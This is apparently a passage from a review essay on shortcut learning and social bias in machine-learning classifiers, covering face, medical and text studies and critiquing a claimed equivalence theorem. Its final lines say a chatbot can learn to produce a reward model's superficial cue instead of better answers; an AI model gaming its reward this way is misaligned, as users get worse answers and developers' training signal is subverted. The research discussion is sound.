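The theory implies that a protected attribute can become a shortcut just by being easy to extract. Testing this requires equally predictive cues, so that only ease of extraction can explain which one a model learns. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which each of several cues predicted the label perfectly, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*.

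For example, a training set might contain only small red squares (class 1), medium green ellipses (class 2) and large blue triangles (class 3). A model could get every answer right using size, colour or shape alone. A small blue ellipse would show which cue it had learned, because the answer is class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. Scimeca and colleagues tested each model on every combination of the cues and scored the same answers separately against each cue. With three classes, a model that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

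They began with drawings of simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained three kinds of network (a plain feedforward network, the convolutional network ResNet20 and a Vision Transformer), each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored at chance for the other cues, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the cues that predicted the label, size became the dominant cue.

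A repeat of the experiment used UTKFace, a set of 33,488 face photographs annotated for age, gender and ethnicity, with two classes for each attribute. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Without ethnicity, they relied most on gender. All the cues predicted the label equally well in training, so a difference in predictiveness cannot explain the ranking. Social sensitivity does not explain it either, because all three cues are protected attributes.

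Scimeca and colleagues attribute the rankings to simplicity. They estimated the complexity of each cue in the drawings by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn its labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed | ResNet20's order of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 |

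The explanation draws on earlier theory that randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. If so, many more weight settings should use colour than orientation, and training should be more likely to end at a setting that uses colour.

To test this, the researchers took networks that already relied on a given cue, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the data with equal cues. Networks that began with colour kept using it even after large disturbances, while those that began with another cue shifted towards colour. From most to least robust, the cues were colour, shape, size and orientation, whereas the table puts size ahead of shape. On faces, the order was again ethnicity, gender and age.

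The evidence for simplicity is weaker for faces than for drawings. The parameter counts cover only the drawings, and Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for ethnicity by comparing skin colour with the colour of the shapes. The experiment does not separate skin colour from other features that vary with ethnicity, such as hair. The preference was also less extreme than with the drawings. None of the three cues fully explained how the networks reached 100% accuracy on images where the cues agreed, and the researchers suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to rely on ethnicity when ethnicity has no statistical advantage over the other cues.

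### Waterbirds and CelebA

In real datasets, cues are rarely equally predictive. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label with 99% reliability, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers enlarged the birds or removed patches of the background or its colour. They found a similar oversensitivity to smiling in CelebA when the label was "attractive". Smiling is not a protected attribute, so the CelebA result is only indirect evidence about social bias.

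Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, compared how quickly a network could learn the true labels and "shortcut labels", which matched the network's actual predictions more closely than the true labels did. The shortcut labels were easier to learn on both Waterbirds and CelebA, where the task was the usual one of predicting blond hair. The common-process account predicts this, but the comparison is partly circular because the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting what the network had learned. In CelebA, the features that their simpler test network learned fastest focused on the edges of the face and the background instead of the hair. That fits reliance on gender, but it could also reflect other differences between the photographs.

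CivilComments gives a more direct look at starvation in social data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) measured how strongly each training example changed a toxicity classifier, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. The majority examples soon had almost no influence. The minority examples had a large influence at first, but it also declined, as would happen if the model gradually memorised them.

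### Generative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input, P(*y* | *x*). They can stop improving once a few features give the right answer. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, P(*x* | *y*). To classify a comment, it compares how probable the text would be as a toxic comment and as a non-toxic one. Li and colleagues reasoned that such a model has to learn the whole input, so learning an easy feature cannot remove the training signal for the others. If starvation is a cause of both problems, this change of objective should affect both.

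They found higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, found the opposite on text. They used CivilComments and a set of film reviews, which they rewrote so that 90% of positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones in Shakespearean English. They then tested models on reviews with randomly assigned styles.

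| Study | Data | Misleading attribute | Discriminative, worst group | Generative, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Waterbirds | Background | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Li and colleagues | CelebA | Gender | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Li and colleagues | CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Film reviews | Writing style | About 27% | Near 0% |
| Kasa and colleagues | CivilComments, large models trained from scratch | Identity mentioned | 42.2% | 36.7% |
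| Kasa and colleagues | CivilComments, pretrained models | Identity mentioned | 44.8% | 32.8% |

Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which may be why their discriminative result on Waterbirds is so far below Sagawa and colleagues' result. On CelebA, a discriminative model trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people reached 68.9%, almost as high as the generative one. There was a gain on CivilComments, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

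Some of the contrary evidence is also hard to interpret. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group in CivilComments and 88.6% on average. About 11% of the comments are toxic, so a model that called every comment non-toxic would get almost the same scores. That model probably failed to learn the task, so its 0% is not evidence that it relied on identity. The larger models did better, but the comparison at that size was between BERT and GPT-2, which differ in more than their objective.

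Kasa and colleagues' synthetic experiments are better controlled. They compared a discriminative and a generative network of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on data with a 90% spurious correlation, and the generative one had lower worst-group accuracy. They argue that a generative model learns the shortcut as part of what each class looks like, so it gives a low probability to examples without the shortcut. Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that the result depends on the data. Their generative method did better than the discriminative one when the core feature varied little within each class, but worse when they made that feature four times as variable.

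Generative classifiers therefore do not reliably avoid shortcuts. But within each study, the effect went in the same direction for harmless and social attributes, which matters more to the question of a common cause. Li and colleagues found an improvement on both, and Kasa and colleagues found a deterioration on both. This is some evidence that the training objective affects the two problems through the same process, although two studies with conflicting results are weak support for it.

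### Bias that changes during training

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) studies spurious correlations and unfairness in a single mathematical model. The data come from two groups, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The groups can differ in size, spread and labelling rule. One linear classifier learns from both groups, and the paper solves the equations that describe how it changes throughout training.

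To model a spurious correlation, they gave the groups the same size, spread and labelling rule, but put their centres far apart and made positive labels more common in one group. Group membership then predicts the label without determining it. Let *η* be the learning rate, *v* the squared distance of each centre from the midpoint (suitably scaled) and Δ the variance within a group. The classifier learns the two features over these timescales:

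- Group membership: 1 / [*η*(*v* + Δ)]
- The true rule: 1 / (*η*Δ)

In their example, *v* is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns group membership 161 times as fast as the true rule. Group membership alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The classifier relies on it almost completely at first, then stops using it and learns the true rule. The shortcut doesn't last as long here as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, where the true rule was nonlinear and exceptions were extremely rare.

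To model unfairness, Jain and colleagues gave two groups the same centre and slightly different labelling rules, then measured the gap between the classifier's errors on each group. Early in training, the classifier improves faster on the group with the larger standard deviation. By the end, if the learning rate is small, the advantage goes to the group with the larger product of data share and standard deviation. A small group with a large standard deviation can therefore be ahead early in training and behind by the end.

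When the groups also have different centres, the advantage can switch between them twice. In one example, the larger group made up 75% of the data and had a variance of 0.1, while the smaller group had a variance of 0.5. The larger group had the advantage first because of the spurious correlation, and the smaller group then gained it because of its greater variance. The larger group had the advantage at the end, as the formula predicts (0.24 for the larger group against 0.18 for the smaller).

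The researchers found similar reversals when they trained small neural networks to detect rotated digits, with image brightness standing in for variance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a group of darker images needed a larger share of the data to reach the same loss as a group of brighter ones. So the size of a gap between groups can depend on when training stops. This may be one reason tuning changed the gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA so much.

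*Bias in Motion* supports the second premise in one sense, since the same algorithm and equations produce both kinds of failure. But its simplest case of unfairness involves no shortcut, so there is no spurious feature to remove. In this case, the groups have the same centre, and the classifier has no useful sign of who belongs to which group. The gap between them arises because a single rule has to serve two groups that need different rules, and it ends up closer to the one that suits one group.

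The model also assumes that every label is correct for its group and that the classifier starts with almost no associations. It therefore leaves out labelling errors that fall mostly on one group and stereotypes learned in pretraining.

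## Causes of social bias that shortcut learning does not explain

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes the strongest claim that shortcuts and social biases are one problem. Mehta defines every bias as the dependence of a model's prediction *Ŷ* on an attribute *A*, given the true label *Y*:

*B* = I(*Ŷ*; *A* | *Y*)

The attribute can be a background, a gender or the hospital that took an X-ray. *B* is zero exactly when the predictions satisfy equalised odds, so it measures in bits how far a model departs from equalised odds. Mehta claims to prove that problems with similar values of *B* have similar worst-group accuracy, and concludes that developers can transfer fixes between such problems.

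The theory has serious errors, and the measure leaves out at least one important cause of social bias: biased labels. If the theory were right, one number would predict a bias's effect, so the cause would matter little.

### Testing the equivalence claim

*B* is accurate only if the labels are. Suppose that doctors missed a quarter of the sick patients in one group and that a model reproduces their records perfectly. Measured against those records, *B* is zero. If the groups were the same size and half of each were sick, *B* measured against correct labels would be about 0.07 bits. Mehta defines *B* using true labels, but developers often have only the recorded ones. Jones and Glocker point out that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on a biased dataset, would reflect the dataset's bias.

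The main theorem is also false as stated. It compares one model on two datasets. Under the theorem, if the two values of *B* differ by at most ε, the worst-group accuracies differ by at most a multiple of √ε/η, where η measures how much the inputs in the two datasets overlap. This implies that the accuracies are equal when ε is zero.

The earlier predictor that follows a core cue with 80% accuracy is a counterexample. Suppose the same cue is only 60% accurate in a second dataset. The predictor ignores the attribute in both datasets, so *B* is zero in both, but the predictor's worst-group accuracy is 80% in the first and 60% in the second. The overlap is 0.8, well above the 0.2 that Mehta gives as a typical minimum. Equal values of *B* don't imply equal accuracy because *B* measures how a model's behaviour differs across groups, not how often the model is correct.

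The proof also uses Fano's inequality in the wrong direction. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on error: if the predictions leave a certain amount of uncertainty about the answer, some errors are unavoidable. Mehta cites it for an upper limit on worst-group error:

Err_worst ≤ [H(*Y* | *A*) + *B*] / log 2

Here H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the attribute is known. In the earlier example, where the attribute matches 90% of labels, this is 0.47 bits. A predictor that always answers "positive" has a *B* of zero, so its worst-group error should be at most 47%. It is actually 100%, because it gets every negative example wrong. The later steps of the proof do not seem to need this limit, but they include the claim that similar values of *B* imply similar losses, which the first counterexample contradicts.

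Mehta also offers a formula that converts the strength of a spurious correlation into an equivalent imbalance between groups. Let α = P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1) − P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 0), and let *r* be the number of positive examples with the attribute divided by the number of negative ones with it. The formula is:

*r* ≈ [(1 + α)/(1 − α)] · P(*Y* = 1)/P(*Y* = 0)

This follows from the definitions if the attribute is symmetric, meaning that the share of positive examples that have it equals the share of negative examples that lack it. P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1) is then (1 + α)/2 and P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 0) is (1 − α)/2, and their ratio is the first factor. For example, an attribute that matches 90% of labels has an α of 0.8 and a ratio of 9 to 1. The formula therefore describes the same dataset in two ways and includes nothing about how a model learns. It is also inaccurate without symmetry. In CelebA, it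 predicts about 0.44 blond women for each woman who is not blond, but the actual figure is 0.32.

The experiments are weaker than the summary suggests. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracy agrees within 3 percentage points for six pairs of problems, but three of the pairs differ by more:

- CelebA and Adult, a dataset for predicting income with gender as the attribute: 3.7 points
- CelebA and CivilComments: 5.1 points
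- CivilComments and MetaShift, a collection of photographs with varying surroundings: 5.8 points

The predicted differences are all within about half a point of the observed ones, but predicting a difference accurately does not show that two problems are equivalent. The last pair is the only one that compares a social attribute with a harmless one, and it has the largest difference. With ordinary training, whose results matter most for a claim about causes, worst-group accuracy was 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult. Debiasing reduced this 24-point gap to between 1.5 and 3.8 points.

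A single measure can still be useful for comparing harmless and social attributes. But two problems can have the same score for different reasons, so the second premise has to be tested separately for each cause.

### Label bias

Label bias means that errors in the training labels are more common for one social group than for another. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) studied underdiagnosis, a common medical form of label bias in which some sick patients are recorded as healthy. They argue that its effect depends on separability, or how easily a model can identify a patient's group.

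Their argument starts by dividing a prediction between the groups:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_a P(*y* | *x*, *a*) · P(*a* | *x*)

The last factor is separability, which is whether an image reveals the patient's group. If it does, the model can learn a different rule for each group, including the faulty rule for the underdiagnosed one. Otherwise, the model has to use one averaged rule for everyone.

Suppose that there are two groups of equal size and that a quarter of the sick patients in Group 1 have the wrong label. Consider an image that indicates disease with probability *p*. A model that can identify the group will learn 0.75*p* for Group 1 and *p* for Group 0. A model that can't will learn 0.875*p* for both. If the model diagnoses disease above 50%, the errors fall on borderline cases:

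| Can the model identify the group? | Group 1 cases it wrongly calls healthy | Group 0 cases it wrongly calls healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *p* between 0.50 and 0.67 | None |
| No | *p* between 0.50 and 0.57 | *p* between 0.50 and 0.57 |

In the second row, both groups lose some accuracy, and a comparison between them would not reveal the problem.

Jones and colleagues tested this on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In each one, they relabeled a random 25% of Group 1's positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. To measure separability, they trained other models to predict the group and calculated their AUC.

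The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy where separability was below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy tended to fall more for Group 1 as separability rose, while Group 0 was mostly unharmed. The exception was a significant loss for men in MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays. They suggest that the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with less data for each.

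However, the datasets differed in more than separability. All the combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, where disease was also much more common, so changing a quarter of the positive labels altered a larger share of all the labels.

| Images | Attributes | Separability (AUC) | Images per dataset | Share of Group 1's labels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Age, race, sex | 0.92 to 0.99 | 127,118 and 183,207 | 16% to 24% |
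| Skin | Age, sex, skin tone | 0.72 to 0.89 | 9,958 and 16,012 | 3% to 7% |
| Retina | Age, sex | 0.64 to 0.81 | 420 | 5% to 8% |

So few labels were altered in the skin and retina datasets that accuracy had less room to fall, and a small drop would be harder to detect with only 420 images. The results fit the theory but don't isolate separability as the cause.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test that uses a harmless attribute, the manufacturer of the scanner. The researchers trained models to classify breast tissue as dense or not dense in mammograms from a single collection. They grouped the images by manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly (an AUC of 1.00). For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a model could not tell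 apart (an AUC of 0.50).

They then changed the labels for one group at a time, switching "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the group's patients with moderately dense tissue. They chose moderate cases because real annotators are more likely to mislabel these. The table shows the share of dense images in the affected group that the model identified.

| Group with altered labels | Share of images | Original labels | Altered training labels | Altered training and validation labels |
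|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When only the training labels were wrong, the two small manufacturers lost 13 to 17 percentage points and the random group lost less than one. Label bias can therefore produce a gap between groups that have no social meaning, and the gap depends on whether the model can recognise the group.

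A group's size also matters. Stanley and colleagues used validation images to set the model's decision threshold so that the model flagged 10% of the images labelled "not dense" as dense. Hologic scanners took most of these images, so with correct validation labels the threshold could adjust to the model's lower scores for Hologic. With altered labels, many dense Hologic images counted as false alarms. Keeping the false alarm rate at 10% then required a higher threshold, and the model missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. A developer who checked the model against the same faulty labels would count more than a quarter of these misses as correct answers.

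Label bias is an error in the labels that exists before training begins, so it is not itself a shortcut, but it can create one. When the labels are wrong for one group, group membership helps predict the recorded label, and ordinary training rewards a model for using it. Jones and colleagues found signs of this when they froze their trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the protected attribute. Models trained on altered labels had encoded more information about the attribute when the groups were more separable, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between separability and encoded information.

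This supports part of the second premise. The model learns to use race or sex the same way it learns to use an image's background, but biased labels make that use look correct. Testing the model on more patients would not expose the problem if the same doctors had underdiagnosed those patients too.

### Under-representation

A model can also perform poorly on a group because it has seen few examples of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate this from spurious correlation. They divide an input into core features *x*_core and an attribute *a*, and rewrite the probability of a label as three factors:

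P(*y* | *x*) = [P(*x*_core | *y*) / P(*x*_core)] · [P(*a* | *y*, *x*_core) / P(*a* | *x*_core)] · P(*y*)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. They use these to define four types of shift between training and use:

- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute predicts the label in training but not in use.
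- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some values of the attribute are missing from training altogether.

Rarity and correlation are easy to confuse, and the equation helps to show the difference. Suppose that 1% of the images with each label show a certain attribute, whatever the core features are. The second factor is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the attribute has no effect on the ideal prediction. If a real model still does badly on those images, the attribute has not misled it about the label. It has had too few examples to learn what the core features look like in that setting. (Yang and colleagues' own definition of attribute imbalance also covers cases where the attribute affects the ideal prediction.)

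Their classification of the four main datasets does not match the division between harmless and social attributes. The table includes their measure of correlation, Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It also gives the difference between the shares of the most and least common labels.

| Dataset | Attribute | Correlation with the label | Difference in label shares | Types of shift |
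|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Harmless | 0.87 | 54 points | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | Harmless | 0.25 | 0.1 points | Attribute imbalance |
| CelebA | Social | 0.31 | 70 points | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| CivilComments | Social | 0.19 | 65 points | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |

One harmless dataset and one social dataset are labeled as having a spurious correlation, and one of each is not. This is evidence that social biases don't have a characteristic type of shift. It also means that low worst-group accuracy on CivilComments doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut, since rarity alone could explain it.

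The boundaries are not sharp, though. The correlation in CelebA (0.31) is much closer to those in MultiNLI (0.25) and CivilComments (0.19) than to the one in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider mislabelling, so their four types do not cover label bias.

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes earlier research which found that image classifiers more often fail to recognise household objects from countries with lower household incomes. For example, they have more trouble recognising bar soap than soap in a pump bottle. The shape of a bar of soap is not a protected attribute, and the classifier may have no information about income. But if bar soap is more common in poorer households and rarer in the training images, the classifier will work less well for those households.

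Wang and Russakovsky tested whether this kind of gap survives further training. They used 12 pairs of facial attributes to represent two versions of one object, such as blond and brown hair for "light hair". They trained some networks on only the first version and others on only the second, then trained all of them further on 128 images, half showing each version. On the second version, networks that had started with the first had an average AUC 0.124 lower than those that had started with the second. Because the further training data were balanced, the gap came from what the networks had or had not seen earlier.

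### Associations learned in pretraining

Many developers adapt a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, to their task. They may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or prompt it with instructions or examples without changing its weights. With either method, the model could retain an association from pretraining that a developer would not find by inspecting the data for the new task.

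Wang and Russakovsky's main experiment tested this for gender. They pretrained one network to classify the people in CelebA as men or women, which made it strongly sensitive to gender. They pretrained three control networks to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other CelebA attributes and compared its false positive rates for men and women.

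For 4 of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), the gap was larger for the network pretrained on gender than for any of the controls. For the other seven it was not. Three things made inheritance more likely:

- a stronger correlation between gender and the attribute in the fine-tuning data
- an attribute that was harder to detect than gender
- fewer fine-tuning images

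The first two match the predictivity and availability that determine which shortcut a model learns. Pretraining on gender seems to make gender more available, so a model can use it before it learns to detect something subtler. The effect can wear off. The network pretrained on gender became about as fair as a control after roughly 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data also reduced the gap. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among people with bags under their eyes from 20% to 30% in the fine-tuning data for MoCo, a widely used pretrained network. The gap in false positive rates fell from 46 percentage points to 27 while the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite an inherited association, at least when it updates the whole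 network. The researchers did not test networks with frozen layers, and they expect other kinds of bias, such as stereotyped depictions, to behave differently.

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so there is less reason to expect an association to disappear. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four language models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. The models had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first from the probabilities the model gave each answer and then from its replies to prompts.

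The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, so the pattern across occupations persisted even where the size of the bias changed. In the largest Llama model, for example, a prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%. In a smaller Llama model, the bias also depended on context, averaging 48.7% for ambiguous sentences but 7.3% for sentences with only one correct reading. The model therefore relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence did not settle the answer.

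The researchers also tried prompts designed to reduce the bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. One prompt, which asserted the opposite of common stereotypes, reversed the pattern in the smaller Llama model (a correlation of −0.62) but had little effect in Falcon (0.87).

Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and the correlation is not surprising because they measured the same weights in two ways. Earlier studies of fine-tuned language models mostly found that bias in the pretrained model was a poor predictor of bias in the fine-tuned one. The methods and measures differ, which makes the findings hard to compare directly. But Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that the findings differ partly because enough new training can overwrite an association, and prompting involves no training.

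Harmless associations persist under prompting too. *SpurLens* (2025) used Waterbirds to test models that accept both images and text, without training them on the dataset's artificial mixture of birds and backgrounds. The prompt listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds and asked whether the image contained one. Every model's accuracy still varied significantly with the background. This is probably because the models had already learned to associate certain birds with water, just as language models associate certain occupations with men or women.

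### A difference in frequency

The examples of scanner manufacturers, bars of soap and backgrounds show that none of these causes is unique to social attributes, so shortcut learning alone does not fully explain even harmless failures.

The causes may still be more common for social attributes. Labels often record decisions by people and institutions, which may treat social groups differently. For example, Stanley and colleagues suggest that a hospital that mainly serves one population might have less experienced radiologists, or that doctors might underdiagnose some genders or racial groups. There is much less reason to expect annotators to systematically mislabel birds photographed on land. Rarity also has social causes. Most images in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, come from richer parts of the world, so objects from poorer households are likely to be rare in it.

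None of these studies measured how often each cause occurs in real datasets, so the difference in frequency is plausible but unproven.

Label bias may also be harder to correct when the attribute is social. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again and correct the record of its density. Whether a comment is toxic depends more on people's judgement, and new annotators may share the prejudices of the first ones. Correcting toxicity labels requires deciding whose judgement should count, and more data from the same source would not help with that decision.

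## Whether the same detection methods find both

The third premise is that the same methods detect harmless shortcuts and social biases. Some social biases come from faulty labels or rare groups, so a method that only looks for shortcuts could miss them. What a method can find depends on which of these questions it answers:

1. Does the feature correlate with the label in the data?
2. Does the model rely on the feature?
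3. Is it wrong for the model to rely on it?

Finding a correlation in the training data does not show that the model relies on it, and even if the model does, that reliance may be acceptable.

### Group audits and counterfactual edits

In a group audit, researchers run a model on labelled examples and compare its accuracy or error rates between groups. Worst-group accuracy and equalised odds are two ways to summarise the results. The procedure is the same whether a group consists of images of waterbirds on land or comments that mention Muslims.

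An audit directly measures unequal performance between groups, which is part of the definition of social bias. An audit is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a gap can have several causes. For example, audits of X-ray models found a performance gap between men and women, but they did not show that the models' reliance on chest drains explained much of it.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't always help detection. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves that no measure based only on observed data can always detect whether a protected attribute influences a model's output. Suppose every comment in a test set that mentions Muslims also contains an insult, and no other comment does. A model that flags mentions of Muslims and a model that flags insults would give identical answers on the whole test set. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about their own criteria, and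 add that access to the input features helps little without assumptions about what the features mean or what causes them.

A counterfactual edit could distinguish the two models. A researcher would delete the insult, keep the mention, and see which model changes its answer. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives to label *y* for input *x*, the effect of an edit is:

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited *x*) − *p*(*y* | original *x*)

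Researchers can edit many inputs and average the change in the model's output to estimate how much the model relies on whatever the edits changed. This works even if the model learned the association in pretraining, because the researchers don't need to see the training data.

| Method | Does the feature correlate with the label? | Does the model rely on it? | Is the reliance wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
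| Statistics on labelled data | Yes | No | No |
| Group audit | No | Only a hint | No |
| Counterfactual edit | No | Yes, if nothing else changed | No |

Each cell shows whether the method can answer the question. Neither audits nor edits reveal label bias on their own. An audit relies on the same faulty labels, and an edit can show that a model uses a patient's sex but not that faulty labels are the reason.

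### How UNMASK finds and tests features

Both methods need someone to suggest a feature to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes up to five surface patterns per batch and writes each one as a rule that a computer can run. One rule checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains a word such as "no", "never" or "nothing".
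2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. GPT-4o repairs faulty rules, and the pipeline merges duplicates.
3. The pipeline tests whether each rule is associated with a label. A rule has to pass on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%. The ten rules with the best scores continue.
4. A small group audit looks at examples where the rule applies but its associated label is incorrect. The feature passes if the model still predicts that label unusually often.
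5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The pipeline runs the rule again to confirm the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.

The third step measures association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the rule applies divided by the odds when it doesn't. A rule needs a ratio of at least 1.5. In MultiNLI, 53% of pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were contradictions, compared with an implied figure of about 28% for the other pairs. The odds are roughly 1.13 and 0.39, and the reported ratio is 2.86.

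In the last step, Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with *p* < 0.01. They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on the task from three random starting points.

### Results on sentence pairs

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after the second step. The final ten included several known shortcuts, such as negation words and high word overlap between the two sentences.

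All ten features passed the group audit for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three features that combine words across the two sentences, such as "there" or "is" in the first and "no" or "none" in the second, affected BERT by 7 to 10 points and had no clear effect on RoBERTa. Both models had the same training data and were tested with the same edits, so this is good evidence that neither a correlation nor an audit can establish that a model relies on a feature.

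| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
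| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The models may well rely on the feature in the last row, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a strong correlation that neither model uses. Its estimated effect is almost the same as that of negation words, but it was tested on only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

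### Results on toxic comments

The clearest evidence that a method designed to find shortcuts can also find social biases comes from CivilComments. The pipeline began with 1,695 proposals and selected ten features, and both models relied on all ten. Six were rules about identity terms, which together covered six of the eight identities that crowdworkers had marked in the dataset. GPT-4o had no access to those marks and was asked for surface patterns, with no mention of protected attributes.

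A simpler method might have missed them. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by the strength of their association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults.

The pipeline missed the other two identities, male and female. One of its rules covered racism and sexism but contained no word for men or women. Mentions of men and women may be too weakly associated with toxicity to pass the filter. A model could still treat comments about women unfairly, so the absence of a rule is not evidence that the classifier is fair to them.

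Removing identity terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points, far more than any effect on MultiNLI. Two things may make these effects look larger than they are:

- Where several features appeared in the same comment, the edit removed them all. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "idiot", some of the drop comes from the insult. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each effect as an upper limit. When they removed one feature at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.
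- The identity can be part of what makes a comment toxic. A call to deport a religious group is less hateful if the edit replaces the group with "some people", even if annotators would still mark it as toxic. Part of the drop may be appropriate.

RoBERTa's additional pretraining seems to have helped with a harmless shortcut but not with a social one, though this is a comparison of only two models. On HANS, a test set where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer half the time, BERT scored 52.4% after ordinary training and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, slightly lower than BERT's 59.0%, and it relied on the identity terms about as much as BERT did.

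### Insults and sentiment words

The largest effect on CivilComments was 67 points, for derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a large part of what toxicity means, so these terms are closer to a core feature than a spurious one, but the pipeline still listed them with the others.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The filter selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. The edits confirmed none of the 8 features they could test in one dataset and none of the 5 in another. They had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the task is meant to detect.

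However, the insults show that the edits do not separate core features from spurious ones. The result on reviews is more likely due to redundancy. Reviews in the first dataset average 231 words, and an edit that removes "excellent" has to keep the review positive, so other positive words remain and the model's answer will probably stay the same. The result shows that the model does not depend on those particular words, but not whether depending on them would be a mistake.

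### Cues in reward-model data

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If the reward model relies on a superficial cue, the chatbot can learn to produce the cue instead of better answers.

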